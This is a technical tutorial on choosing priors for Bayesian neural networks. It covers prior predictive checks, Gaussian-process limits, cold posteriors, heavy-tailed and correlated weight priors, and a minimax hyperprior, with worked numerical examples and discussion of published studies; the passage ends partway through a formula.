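# Choosing priors for Bayesian neural networks, including improper and input-dependent priors

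## What a prior does in a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single fitted values. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and ordinary training searches for one setting of them that fits the labelled examples. A Bayesian network instead averages the predictions of many settings, counting each one according to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the examples. Where the predictions disagree, the training data doesn't determine the answer, which is useful for a user to know. This approach requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each setting is before any labels are seen. Researchers still disagree about how to choose the prior, mostly because nobody has opinions about individual weights.

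### Bayes' rule with one weight

A minimal example is a straight line through the origin with noisy labels, $y = wx + \varepsilon$, where $w$ is the only weight and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The prior is $p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a single point, $x = 1$ with label $y = 2$.

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability the model gives to the observed label for a given weight. Here it is highest at $w = 2$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and normalises the product, which gives the posterior:

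$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The denominator, the marginal likelihood, does not depend on $w$, so people often drop it and write that the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. In the example the posterior is $\mathcal{N}(1, \tfrac12)$. Its mean is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the observed value of 2 because the prior and the likelihood have the same variance.

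To predict the label $y^*$ at a new input $x^*$, one averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

At $x^* = 3$, the posterior predictive distribution is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance $9 \times \tfrac12 + 1 = 5.5$. Replacing the posterior with the prior $p(w)$ gives the prior predictive distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 10 at the same input. Computing it requires no labels, so a modeller can inspect it before training.

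In a model with few weights, the prior matters less as data accumulate. For example, let $y = wx + \varepsilon$, with unit noise variance and a zero-mean Gaussian prior on $w$. After one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, reducing the prior variance from 1 to 0.1 lowers the posterior mean from 1 to about 0.18. After a hundred observations at $x = 1$ averaging 2, the two priors give posterior means of 1.98 and 1.82. The prior's influence may not fade this way in neural networks, which commonly have far more weights than training examples. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is often cited as the reason it fades, but Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warns that many applications violate the theorem's conditions and that the prior can strongly influence the posterior in high dimensions.

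### The same rule for a classifier

A network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers for each input, the logits $f_1(x, w), \dots, f_K(x, w)$, where $w$ now stands for all the weights together. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x, w) = \frac{e^{f_k(x, w)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x, w)}}.$$

For $n$ independent training examples the likelihood is the product of the probabilities the network gives to the correct labels, so

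$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The posterior predictive is the same integral as before, now over millions of dimensions. In practice, we draw $M$ weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their class probabilities.

Ordinary neural network training is closely related to Bayesian inference. The negative logarithm of the softmax likelihood is the cross-entropy loss, and a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ adds the weight decay penalty $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Minimising the sum finds the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) argues that this is still not Bayesian in the sense that matters, because it relies on one setting instead of averaging over many. Its example is a flat prior, which has equal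 density everywhere. A flat prior does not move the optimum, which depends only on density, but it can change the average a great deal, because the average also depends on the volume of weight space around each setting. A prior that is harmless as a regulariser may therefore be a bad prior for a Bayesian network.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels that more data of the same kind cannot remove. If half of all careful readers would label a scrawled digit 4 and the other half 9, a thousand more labels for it would still split about evenly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right. If a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given a photograph of a fox, weight settings that agree on every training photograph may disagree about the fox, and training on labelled foxes would resolve the disagreement.

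The average prediction can be identical in the two cases. Suppose two weight settings have equal posterior probability. If both give the digit a probability of 0.5 for "4", the average is 0.5. If one gives the fox 0.99 for "dog" and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5. The usual way to separate them uses entropy $\mathrm{H}$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{H}\big[p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\,\mathrm{H}\big[p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}.$$

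The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both images. For the digit, all of it is aleatoric. For the fox, only 0.08 bits are aleatoric, and the other 0.92 come from disagreement between the weight settings. The straight-line model's predictive variance splits in the same way. At $x^* = 3$ it is 5.5, of which 4.5 comes from not knowing $w$ and 1 from the noise.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than the formula suggests. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a recording of the pen strokes might show that the writer meant a 4. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model. Its example is a coin toss, which is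 random in most models but largely predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a more practical problem. With finite data, the "aleatoric" term is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and the estimate can be far off. Both terms are computed from the model, so a bad prior can distort both.

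### Why weights are an awkward place to state a belief

A doctor may be confident that risk rises smoothly with blood pressure, and an engineer may want a classifier to assign equal probability to each class before seeing any data. These are beliefs about a network's outputs, but Bayes' rule needs a density over its weights, and a single weight deep inside the network has no meaning apart from the others.

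Many weight settings also give exactly the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 100 units has $100!$ orderings, roughly $10^{158}$. Rescaling weights can also leave the function unchanged while greatly changing the prior density. A unit with the common ReLU activation computes $v \max(0, ux)$, so the settings $u = 1, v = 1$ and $u = 10, v = 0.1$ define the same function. Under a standard Gaussian prior, however, the density at the first is about $2 \times 10^{21}$ times the density at the second. The density at any one weight setting is therefore a poor guide to how plausible the prior makes a function. That depends on the total probability of all the settings that produce the function, or something close to it.

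This is why Wilson holds that the prior over functions is the one that matters. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) share this view in *Position*, their case for Bayesian deep learning. They are fairly relaxed about vague weight priors because the architecture determines much of the prior over functions. A convolutional network treats a shifted image much like the original whatever its weights are, so even a vague prior on its weights implies a structured prior on functions. Fortuin is more worried. A standard Gaussian, though it looks uninformative, puts nearly all its probability in high dimensions on a thin spherical shell (with a million weights, at distance 1,000 from the origin, give or take about 1), and few people would defend that shell as prior knowledge. Both positions can be right, since a good architecture narrows the range of functions without guaranteeing that the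 weight prior spreads its probability sensibly among them.

### Gaussian processes, where the answer is exact

A Gaussian process lets a person state beliefs about outputs and compute the consequences exactly. It is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function (often zero) and a kernel define it, and the kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is $k(x, x') = \exp(-\lambda (x - x')^2)$, which encodes the belief that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly the covariance falls as the inputs move apart.

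Suppose the training inputs are $X$, the labels $\mathbf{y}$ carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean function is zero. Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the vector of kernel values between the new input $x^*$ and each training input. Then the posterior for $f(x^*)$ is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x^*, x^*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*.$$

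With one observation $y = 1$ at $x = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the formulas give a mean of 0.91 and a variance of 0.09 at $x^* = 0$, and a mean of 0.33 and a variance of 0.88 at $x^* = 1$. By $x^* = 3$ the mean is almost 0 and the variance almost 1, so the posterior at that point is almost the same as the prior. Many people want a Bayesian neural network to behave like this away from its data.

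The straight-line model is itself a Gaussian process, with kernel $k(x, x') = x x'$, and the formulas above reproduce its mean of 3 and variance of 4.5 at $x^* = 3$. As Fortuin recounts, a network with one hidden layer and independent weight priors of finite, suitably scaled variance also becomes a Gaussian process as the layer's width goes to infinity, and later work extended the result to deep networks. A Gaussian process is therefore the natural standard of comparison for a network prior, although the exact formulas require Gaussian noise, which rules out softmax classification, and the matrix inverse takes a lot of computation with many training points.

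### Approximating the posterior

No formula of this kind exists for the posterior of an ordinary network, so every experiment on priors has to approximate it, and the choice of approximation can change the result.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact posterior. It draws samples by simulating a particle that moves over the posterior's landscape, and given enough steps the samples come from the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on modern networks using 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They compared independent runs using a standard statistic that is near 1 when the runs agree. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews, but very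 high for some individual weights. The runs largely agreed on the predictions even though they had reached different regions of weight space.

Stochastic-gradient sampling is a related method that needs less computation. It takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each step, so that the weights move around the posterior instead of settling at one point. The small batches and finite step size introduce some bias.

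Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to bring their product as close as possible to the posterior. Treating the weights as independent reduces computation but misses every correlation between them. The Laplace approximation first trains the network normally, then centres a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss there. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages the predictions. It was proposed as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but Izmailov and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference's were.

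### Temperature and cold posteriors

Many experiments add one more dial. For a temperature $T > 0$, the tempered posterior is

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives Bayes' rule. A value below 1 sharpens the distribution, giving a cold posterior, and a value above 1 spreads it out. In the one-weight example, $T = 0.1$ turns the posterior $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5)$ into $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.05)$. Some researchers raise only the likelihood to the power $1/T$, which in the same example gives a mean of 1.82 and a variance of 0.09. The two conventions can give very different results, so it helps to check which one an experiment used.

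If the prior and likelihood are right and the calculation is exact, $T = 1$ should perform best. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that $T = 1$ did poorly for deep networks and that cooling improved predictions significantly. They named this the cold posterior effect, and a bad prior was an obvious possible cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) supports a milder interpretation, that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood. The one-weight example illustrates this, since a prior variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.1 give exactly the $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.05)$ above at $T = 1$.

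The prior may not be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues saw little sign of the effect with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and traced most of it to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, left augmentation out and still found a pronounced effect with mean-field methods, and a much weaker one with methods that train a set of networks together and push them apart. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) gives one likely reason. It proves that in linear regression, the mean-field approximation makes the weights look too certain but, on average, makes predictions too uncertain for inputs like the training data. Cooling can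 correct for this excess predictive uncertainty. So when a network predicts better at $T = 0.01$, the cause may be the prior, the likelihood or the approximation, and the improvement alone is not enough to tell which.

### The decisions, in order

Someone building a Bayesian neural network first has to decide whether to state the prior on the weights, where the calculation needs it, or on class probabilities or function values, which people have beliefs about. They also have to check whether the prior can be normalised, since some popular flat priors are improper, meaning that their integral is infinite. Finally, they have to decide what data, if any, the prior may depend on. The labels are ruled out because the likelihood already uses them, but the prior could depend on the training inputs, because the model only predicts labels given inputs.

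The last decision is how to test the result, and even the one-weight model shows why testing matters. Its epistemic variance is zero at $x^* = 0$, however little data it was trained on, and 5,000 at $x^* = 100$. Both values are unintended consequences of combining a harmless-looking $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ prior on $w$ with the model $y = wx$, and a modeller who looked only at the prior would have missed them.

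## Setting a Gaussian prior on the weights and checking what it implies

The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network is an independent zero-mean Gaussian on every weight and every bias (a bias is the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum). That leaves only the variances to choose. Most people can recognise an absurd function when they see one, so the practical approach is to pick some variances, look at the functions they produce, and revise. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check, and it goes as follows:

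1. Write down the prior, $p(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, 0, \sigma_{l(i)}^2)$, with one variance $\sigma_l^2$ for each layer $l$.
2. Divide each layer's weight variance by the number of units feeding into it. Without this step, widening a layer inflates everything after it.
3. Draw a complete set of weights from the prior. Repeat this perhaps a hundred times.
4. Run the same inputs through every draw, including training inputs and some novel ones.
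5. Look at the draws one at a time. For a classifier, look at how large the logits are, how confident the predictions are, and whether the predicted class changes from one input to the next.
6. If the functions look absurd, change the variances, rescale the inputs or change the architecture, and start again.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take a network with one input $x$, one hidden layer of $H$ ReLU units and one output:

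$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j \max(0,\; a_j + u_j x).$$

Give $u_j$, $a_j$ and $b$ variance 1, and give the output weights $v_j$ variance $1/H$. The sum $a_j + u_j x$ is then Gaussian with variance $1 + x^2$. The ReLU sets the negative half of this distribution to zero, so the mean square of the unit's output is $(1 + x^2)/2$. Each unit adds $\frac{1}{H} \cdot \frac{1 + x^2}{2}$ to the variance of $f(x)$, there are $H$ units, and the output bias adds 1:

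$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = 1 + \frac{1 + x^2}{2}.$$

The standard deviation of $f(x)$ is about 1.2 at $x = 0$, 7.2 at $x = 10$ and 71 at $x = 100$. Suppose $x$ is a patient's age in years and $f(x)$ is the log-odds of having some disease. At age 80 the standard deviation is about 57, and in roughly 94% of draws the network gives the patient a probability above 99% or below 1%. It is unreasonable to believe this before seeing any patients. The simplest fix is to standardise the input by subtracting the mean age and dividing by the standard deviation of age. Most inputs then lie between −2 and 2, where the standard deviation of $f(x)$ is between 1.2 and 1.9.

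Forgetting the width scaling causes a similar problem. If the $v_j$ have variance 1 and there are 1,000 hidden units, the standard deviation at $x = 1$ is about 32, compared with 1.4 with the scaling. Suppose the network has ten such outputs followed by a softmax. Without the scaling, the largest logit exceeds the second largest by about 17 on average, or odds of more than ten million to one. The softmax is saturated, meaning that one class gets nearly all the probability. With the scaling, the average gap is about 0.76, or odds of roughly two to one.

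The variance also does not describe the shape of the draws. Each hidden unit puts one bend in the function, at $x = -a_j/u_j$. Under this prior, half of the bends fall between −1 and 1, and about 94% fall between −10 and 10. Beyond that range, a draw is close to a straight line, which is one reason to include novel inputs in the check.

### The infinite-width limit

The variance formula holds at any width, but the full distribution of the outputs becomes simple only when the hidden layer is very wide. The output is a bias plus a sum of $H$ independent and identically distributed terms, and by the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same argument applies jointly to the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in the 1990s.

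Since the mean is zero, the kernel is all that remains to find. For the network above it is

$$k(x, x') = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{(1 + x^2)(1 + x'^2)}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $(1, x)$ and $(1, x')$. Setting $x = x'$ makes $\theta$ zero and gives back the variance formula. This is the arccosine kernel, with a bias term added. It implies a correlation of 0.89 between the outputs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and of 0.66 between those at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$.

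Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks. They let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that the input to each layer is already a Gaussian process when they reach it. The kernel of layer $l$ then follows from the kernel of the layer below:

$$K^{l}(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

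where $\phi$ is the activation function, $\sigma_b^2$ is the bias variance, $\sigma_w^2$ is the weight variance before the division by width, and $(z, z')$ is a pair of Gaussian variables with covariances taken from $K^{l-1}$. For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, and for other activations a computer can tabulate it. Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, treated the case in which all the layers grow together, at different rates. Fortuin adds that, under mild conditions, when the prior converges to a limit the posterior converges too.

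Much of the prior predictive check for a very wide network can therefore be done without drawing any weights, by reading variances and correlations off the kernel. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs at right angles rises with depth. The recursion gives 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.74 after five, 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after twenty. In a deep enough network of this kind, a draw from the prior gives almost the same output for every input of the same length.

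How well the limit describes useful networks is less clear. Lee and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with trained networks on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They treated the class labels as regression targets so that the exact formulas applied. The trained networks became more accurate with width and approached the accuracy of the Gaussian process, which typically beat them. These were fully connected networks, though, and later authors have been more critical. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that the limit fixes the kernel in advance, whereas training a finite network amounts in many ways to learning a kernel from the data. They advise against treating the limit as a replacement for the network.

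### What finite and deep networks do differently

At finite width the outputs have the same variance but heavier tails. In the one-layer example, $f(x)$ is exactly Gaussian once the hidden weights and biases are fixed, with a variance that depends on how active the hidden units are. Averaging over the hidden layer mixes Gaussians of different variances, and the mixture has more mass near zero and in the tails than a single Gaussian of the same variance. Two logits of the same network are uncorrelated, but because they share the hidden layer, when one is unusually large in magnitude the other probably is too.

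Each further layer multiplies the variance by another random factor, so the effect compounds. A standard measure of tail weight is the kurtosis, $\mathbb{E}[f^4] / (\mathbb{E}[f^2])^2$, which is 3 for any zero-mean Gaussian. For a ReLU network without biases, with $L$ hidden layers of $H$ units each, it works out to

$$3\left(1 + \frac{5}{H}\right)^{L}.$$

With 100 units per layer, the kurtosis is 3.15 for one hidden layer, 4.9 for ten and 34 for fifty. Ten layers of 1,000 units also give 3.15, so kurtosis depends roughly on the ratio of depth to width. The Gaussian approximation is reliable for a wide, shallow network. In a deep, narrow one, most draws from the prior give smaller outputs than the variance suggests and a few give much larger ones, which a sample of a hundred draws may miss.

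Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derived the whole distribution for networks of this type, without biases. For a given draw and input, some ReLU units are on and the rest output zero, so the network acts as a smaller linear network made of the active units. Noci and colleagues computed the density for each possible number of active units per layer and added these densities together, weighted by their probabilities. The sum includes a spike at exactly zero, for the draws in which every unit in some layer is off. The probability of that is

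$$1 - \prod_{i} \left(1 - 2^{-d_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the width of hidden layer $i$. For one hidden layer of 5 units it is 3%, and for ten such layers it is 27%. At ordinary widths it is negligible. As depth grows, the moments approach those of a Gaussian whose variance is itself log-normal, which is what one would expect from multiplying many random factors.

Noci and colleagues also turned the variance calculation round. For a bias-free ReLU network the output variance at $x$ is

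$$\lVert x \rVert^2\, \sigma_1^2 \prod_{l=2}^{L+1} \frac{\sigma_l^2\, d_{l-1}}{2},$$

so choosing $\sigma_l^2 = 2/d_{l-1}$ for every layer after the first makes all the later factors equal to 1. This is the scaling that Kaiming He and colleagues proposed for initialising ReLU networks, and the 2 compensates for the half of the signal that the ReLU removes. Noci and colleagues' "generalized He priors" let a modeller specify the output variance directly and derive the layer variances from it. That is a much easier number to have an opinion about. It fixes only the variance, however, and leaves the correlations and the tails wherever the architecture puts them.

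### Draws from the prior of an image classifier

The best-known prior predictive check in this literature is in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Wenzel and colleagues drew the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, from a standard Gaussian prior and averaged each draw's predicted class probabilities over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Typical draws put most of the probability on the same few classes for every image, whereas a draw that assigned different images to different classes would have produced a fairly even average. They concluded that the standard Gaussian was a poor prior for this network.

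When they averaged 100 draws, the result was close to uniform over the ten classes. The prior treats the classes symmetrically, so the average over draws must be even whatever the variance. As with the photograph of the fox, confident draws that contradict each other can produce an even average, which is why step 5 is to examine the draws one at a time.

Wilson and Izmailov replied that this behaviour is an artefact of the prior's scale. They reproduced it with a similar network and a prior variance of 10, and attributed it to logits so large that the softmax saturates. With the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2 I)$ and a smaller $\alpha$, individual draws spread their probability over the classes reasonably well. They suggested choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation or using the value implied by standard weight decay, which was 0.24 in their case. They give the near-optimal range for performance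 as 0.01 to 0.1 in one place and 0.1 to 0.3 in another, so these values are only a rough guide. They also argued that a bad scale does little lasting harm. Starting from the prior with variance 10, they drew posterior samples after 10, 100 and 1,000 training images and found that the data quickly corrected the size of the logits.

Wenzel and colleagues had already tried rescaling, which weakens this reply. In an appendix they used He's variances for the weights and variance 1 for the biases, and the draws still favoured the same classes for all images. They suspected the biases and reduced their standard deviation to $10^{-6}$, but the draws were still concentrated. For a typical $3 \times 3$ convolution with 16 to 64 input channels, He's rule gives a standard deviation between about 0.12 and 0.06, which is no larger than the values Wilson and Izmailov recommend. The two groups used slightly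 different versions of the network, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Draws from the prior can be too confident, and they can give the same answer for every image. Part of the dispute is that the prior variance mainly affects the confidence. Wilson and Izmailov themselves prove that in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the prior standard deviation of each layer $i$ by $\alpha_i$ only multiplies the output by $\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n$. In a 20-layer network, lowering every standard deviation from 1 to 0.9 shrinks the logits by a factor of about 8. The predictions become less confident, but the ranking of the classes for each image stays the same. The proof does not cover residual connections or batch normalisation, both common in image classifiers. In networks with sigmoid activations, the variance also changes how quickly the function varies.

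They also found that, for a ResNet-20 with a standard Gaussian prior, the average correlation between one logit's values on different CIFAR-10 images was about 0.9. If a draw from the prior gives one photograph a high "truck" logit, it probably does the same for nearly all of them, and shrinking the logits does not change that. Wenzel and colleagues had the same problem generating artificial data from a small fully connected network. A standard deviation of 1 put all the outputs in a single class, while 0.05 spread the labels more evenly but made them barely depend on the input. They settled on He's scaling for the weights and 0.05 for the biases.

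It is harder to say how much a preference shared by all images matters, because the data can easily remove it. A few labelled examples of other classes contradict it. Wilson and Izmailov think the part of the prior worth caring about is the pattern of differences between images, which remains after the shared preference is gone. They drew weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and found that its logits were more strongly correlated for MNIST digits of the same class than for digits of different classes, at every prior scale they tried. Unlike the overall scale, this structure continues to influence the posterior even with very large datasets. They have a good case that Wenzel's pictures exaggerate the problem, but rescaling the variance is only a partial cure. It did not remove the cold posterior effect in Wenzel's experiments, though *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation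 and the Prior* (2021) reproduced that effect with curation, data augmentation or the prior alone.

### What training does to the prior's scale

If the data quickly correct the scale, choosing it carefully may have little effect on the trained model. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tested this with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. They sampled the posterior for all 240 combinations of 15 prior scales and 16 temperatures. For each scale, they also drew weights from the prior and measured the draws' average confidence, meaning the probability given to the most likely class.

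The prior's scale completely determined the confidence of the prior draws. At very small scales the logits were near zero and the confidence was close to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and it rose steadily with the scale. The confidence of the posterior hardly responded to the scale and depended mostly on the temperature. At $T = 1$ it was low for every scale, but some cold posteriors reached 99% confidence even though draws from their prior had been close to 10%.

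Two priors can imply very different confidence before training and still lead to nearly the same fitted predictions, as a model with a single parameter shows. Let the log-odds of a label be a single number $w$, the same for all inputs, with a Gaussian prior. Draws from the prior have an average confidence of about 68% when its standard deviation is 1 and about 94% when it is 10. After 1,000 labels, of which 900 are positive, the most probable value of $w$ gives a positive label a probability of 89.8% under the first prior and 90.0% under the second. The data outweigh the prior, as in the straight-line model with a hundred observations.

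The ResNet20 experiment covered only one network and one dataset, and Marek and colleagues used their lowest-fidelity sampling for it, with 16 samples per posterior and 1,000 passes through the data per sample, compared with 10,000 or more in their other experiments. They also trained with data augmentation, which softens the likelihood and leads to underfitting at $T = 1$. That probably explains why the untempered posteriors all had low confidence. We can't tell from this experiment whether the prior scale would matter more without augmentation. Still, the result suggests that widening a Gaussian prior is unlikely to make a network more confident. Marek and colleagues concluded that a prior meant to control confidence has to refer to the network's predictions directly.

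### What a prior predictive check can establish

Checking what the prior implies takes minutes and will expose mistakes such as a missing width factor, inputs in the wrong units, a saturated softmax or a network whose output barely depends on its input.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because a hundred draws show what is typical under the prior, and a trained network is not typical. Random draws classify CIFAR-10 at about chance level, and no feasible number of them would include one that fits the training set. The check therefore doesn't sample the region of weight space where the posterior is concentrated. Two priors can produce similar-looking draws and still differ in how much probability they give to that region or to each good solution within it.

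The check also covers only the inputs and summaries that the modeller thought to look at. Where the labels determine the answer, a poor prior may do little harm, as with the overall confidence in Marek's experiment. On novel inputs the labels constrain the predictions less, so the prior has more influence. In the infinitely wide version of the one-input network above, a single noise-free label at $x = 10$ reduces the standard deviation of the log-odds at $x = 100$ from 71 to about 11, which most people would still find far too large.

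Revising the variances until the draws look reasonable uses only beliefs and inputs, but choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation, as Wilson and Izmailov suggest, uses the labels, so the result is no longer strictly a prior. They accept this and compare it to empirical Bayes, a long-established practice of fitting the prior to the data, but acknowledge that using the same data twice can lead to miscalibrated predictions. A modeller who does this should test the final model on labels that were not used to choose $\alpha$.

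## Other weight priors and how much the choice matters

Researchers have tried changing the variance, shape and centre of the default Gaussian prior, as well as its assumption that the weights are independent. Some base the new prior on the statistics of trained networks, some derive it from decision theory, and some learn it from data. Much of the apparent conflict between experiments comparing these priors comes from differences in the networks and in the approximations to the posterior.

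### Heavy tails and correlated filters

A heavy-tailed distribution gives large values more probability than a Gaussian of the same variance does. The usual choices are the Laplace distribution, with density proportional to $e^{-|w|/b}$, and the Student-t distribution, with density proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu + 1)/2}.$$

The Student-t prior has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, are smaller. At $\nu = 1$ it is the Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches a Gaussian. The probability that a weight lies more than five standard deviations from zero is about 1 in 1.7 million under a Gaussian prior and 1 in 1,200 under a Laplace prior.

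The shape of the prior affects how strongly it shrinks weights of different sizes. Take the straight-line model again, with one observation at $x = 1$, unit noise variance and prior variance 1. With a Gaussian prior, the most probable weight is half the label, so it is 5 for a label of 10 and 0.5 for a label of 1. A Laplace prior of the same variance instead subtracts $\sqrt{2}$ from the label, stopping at zero, so the most probable weights are 8.6 and 0. The Laplace prior suits a network in which most weights do very little and a few do a lot.

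In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for such patterns in networks trained in the ordinary way, without a prior. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the weights were heavy-tailed in the early layers and close to Gaussian in the later ones.

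They also found that neighbouring weights within a $3 \times 3$ convolutional filter were strongly correlated. To build this into a prior, they kept the Gaussian but gave the weights at positions $j$ and $j'$ of the same filter the covariance

$$\sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{d(j, j')}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance in pixels and $\sigma = \lambda = 1$. Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners 0.06. The effect is easiest to see in what a filter responds to. For a patch of uniform brightness, the response is the sum of the nine weights, and its variance is 25 under this prior compared with 9 for independent weights. For a checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ it is 4.2 instead of 9. The prior favours filters that pick up smooth patterns.

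This procedure takes only the general shape of the prior from the trained networks. But Fortuin and colleagues trained those networks on some of the datasets they later used to test the priors, so the labels slightly influenced the choice of prior.

### Random scales and a worst-case guarantee

One way to draw a weight from a Student-t distribution is to draw a variance from an inverse-gamma distribution and then draw the weight from a Gaussian with that variance. Any prior built this way is a scale mixture, and the distribution of the variance is called a hyperprior. There are many possible hyperpriors. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), for example, extends one called the Dirichlet horseshoe from regression models to networks.

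Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, derive a hyperprior from statistical decision theory. Let $\theta$ be the network's $p$ outputs at one fixed input, and let the observation $Y$ be $\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 on each output. The risk of an estimator $\delta(Y)$ is its expected squared error, $\mathbb{E}\lVert \delta(Y) - \theta \rVert^2$, which generally depends on $\theta$. The estimator $\delta(Y) = Y$ has risk $p$ for every $\theta$, and no estimator has a lower worst-case risk. An estimator is therefore minimax if its risk never exceeds $p$. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator has risk at least as low for every $\theta$ and lower for some.

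A Gaussian prior of variance 1 fails the minimax test. Its posterior mean is $Y/2$, which has risk $(p + \lVert \theta \rVert^2)/4$. With ten outputs, this exceeds the minimax risk of 10 once $\lVert \theta \rVert^2$ is above 30. Coulson and Wells prove that a deep ReLU network with fixed weight variances also fails. Depth helps by making the tails heavier, but at any fixed depth the estimator still shrinks large signals too much. Adding width changes only the constants.

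Their remedy is to make the variance of the output random. Write $W$ for the variance that $\theta$ has once the activity of the hidden units is fixed. They give $W$ the density

$$h(w) = \left(\tfrac{p}{2} - 2\right)(1 + w)^{-(p/2 - 1)}, \qquad w > 0,$$

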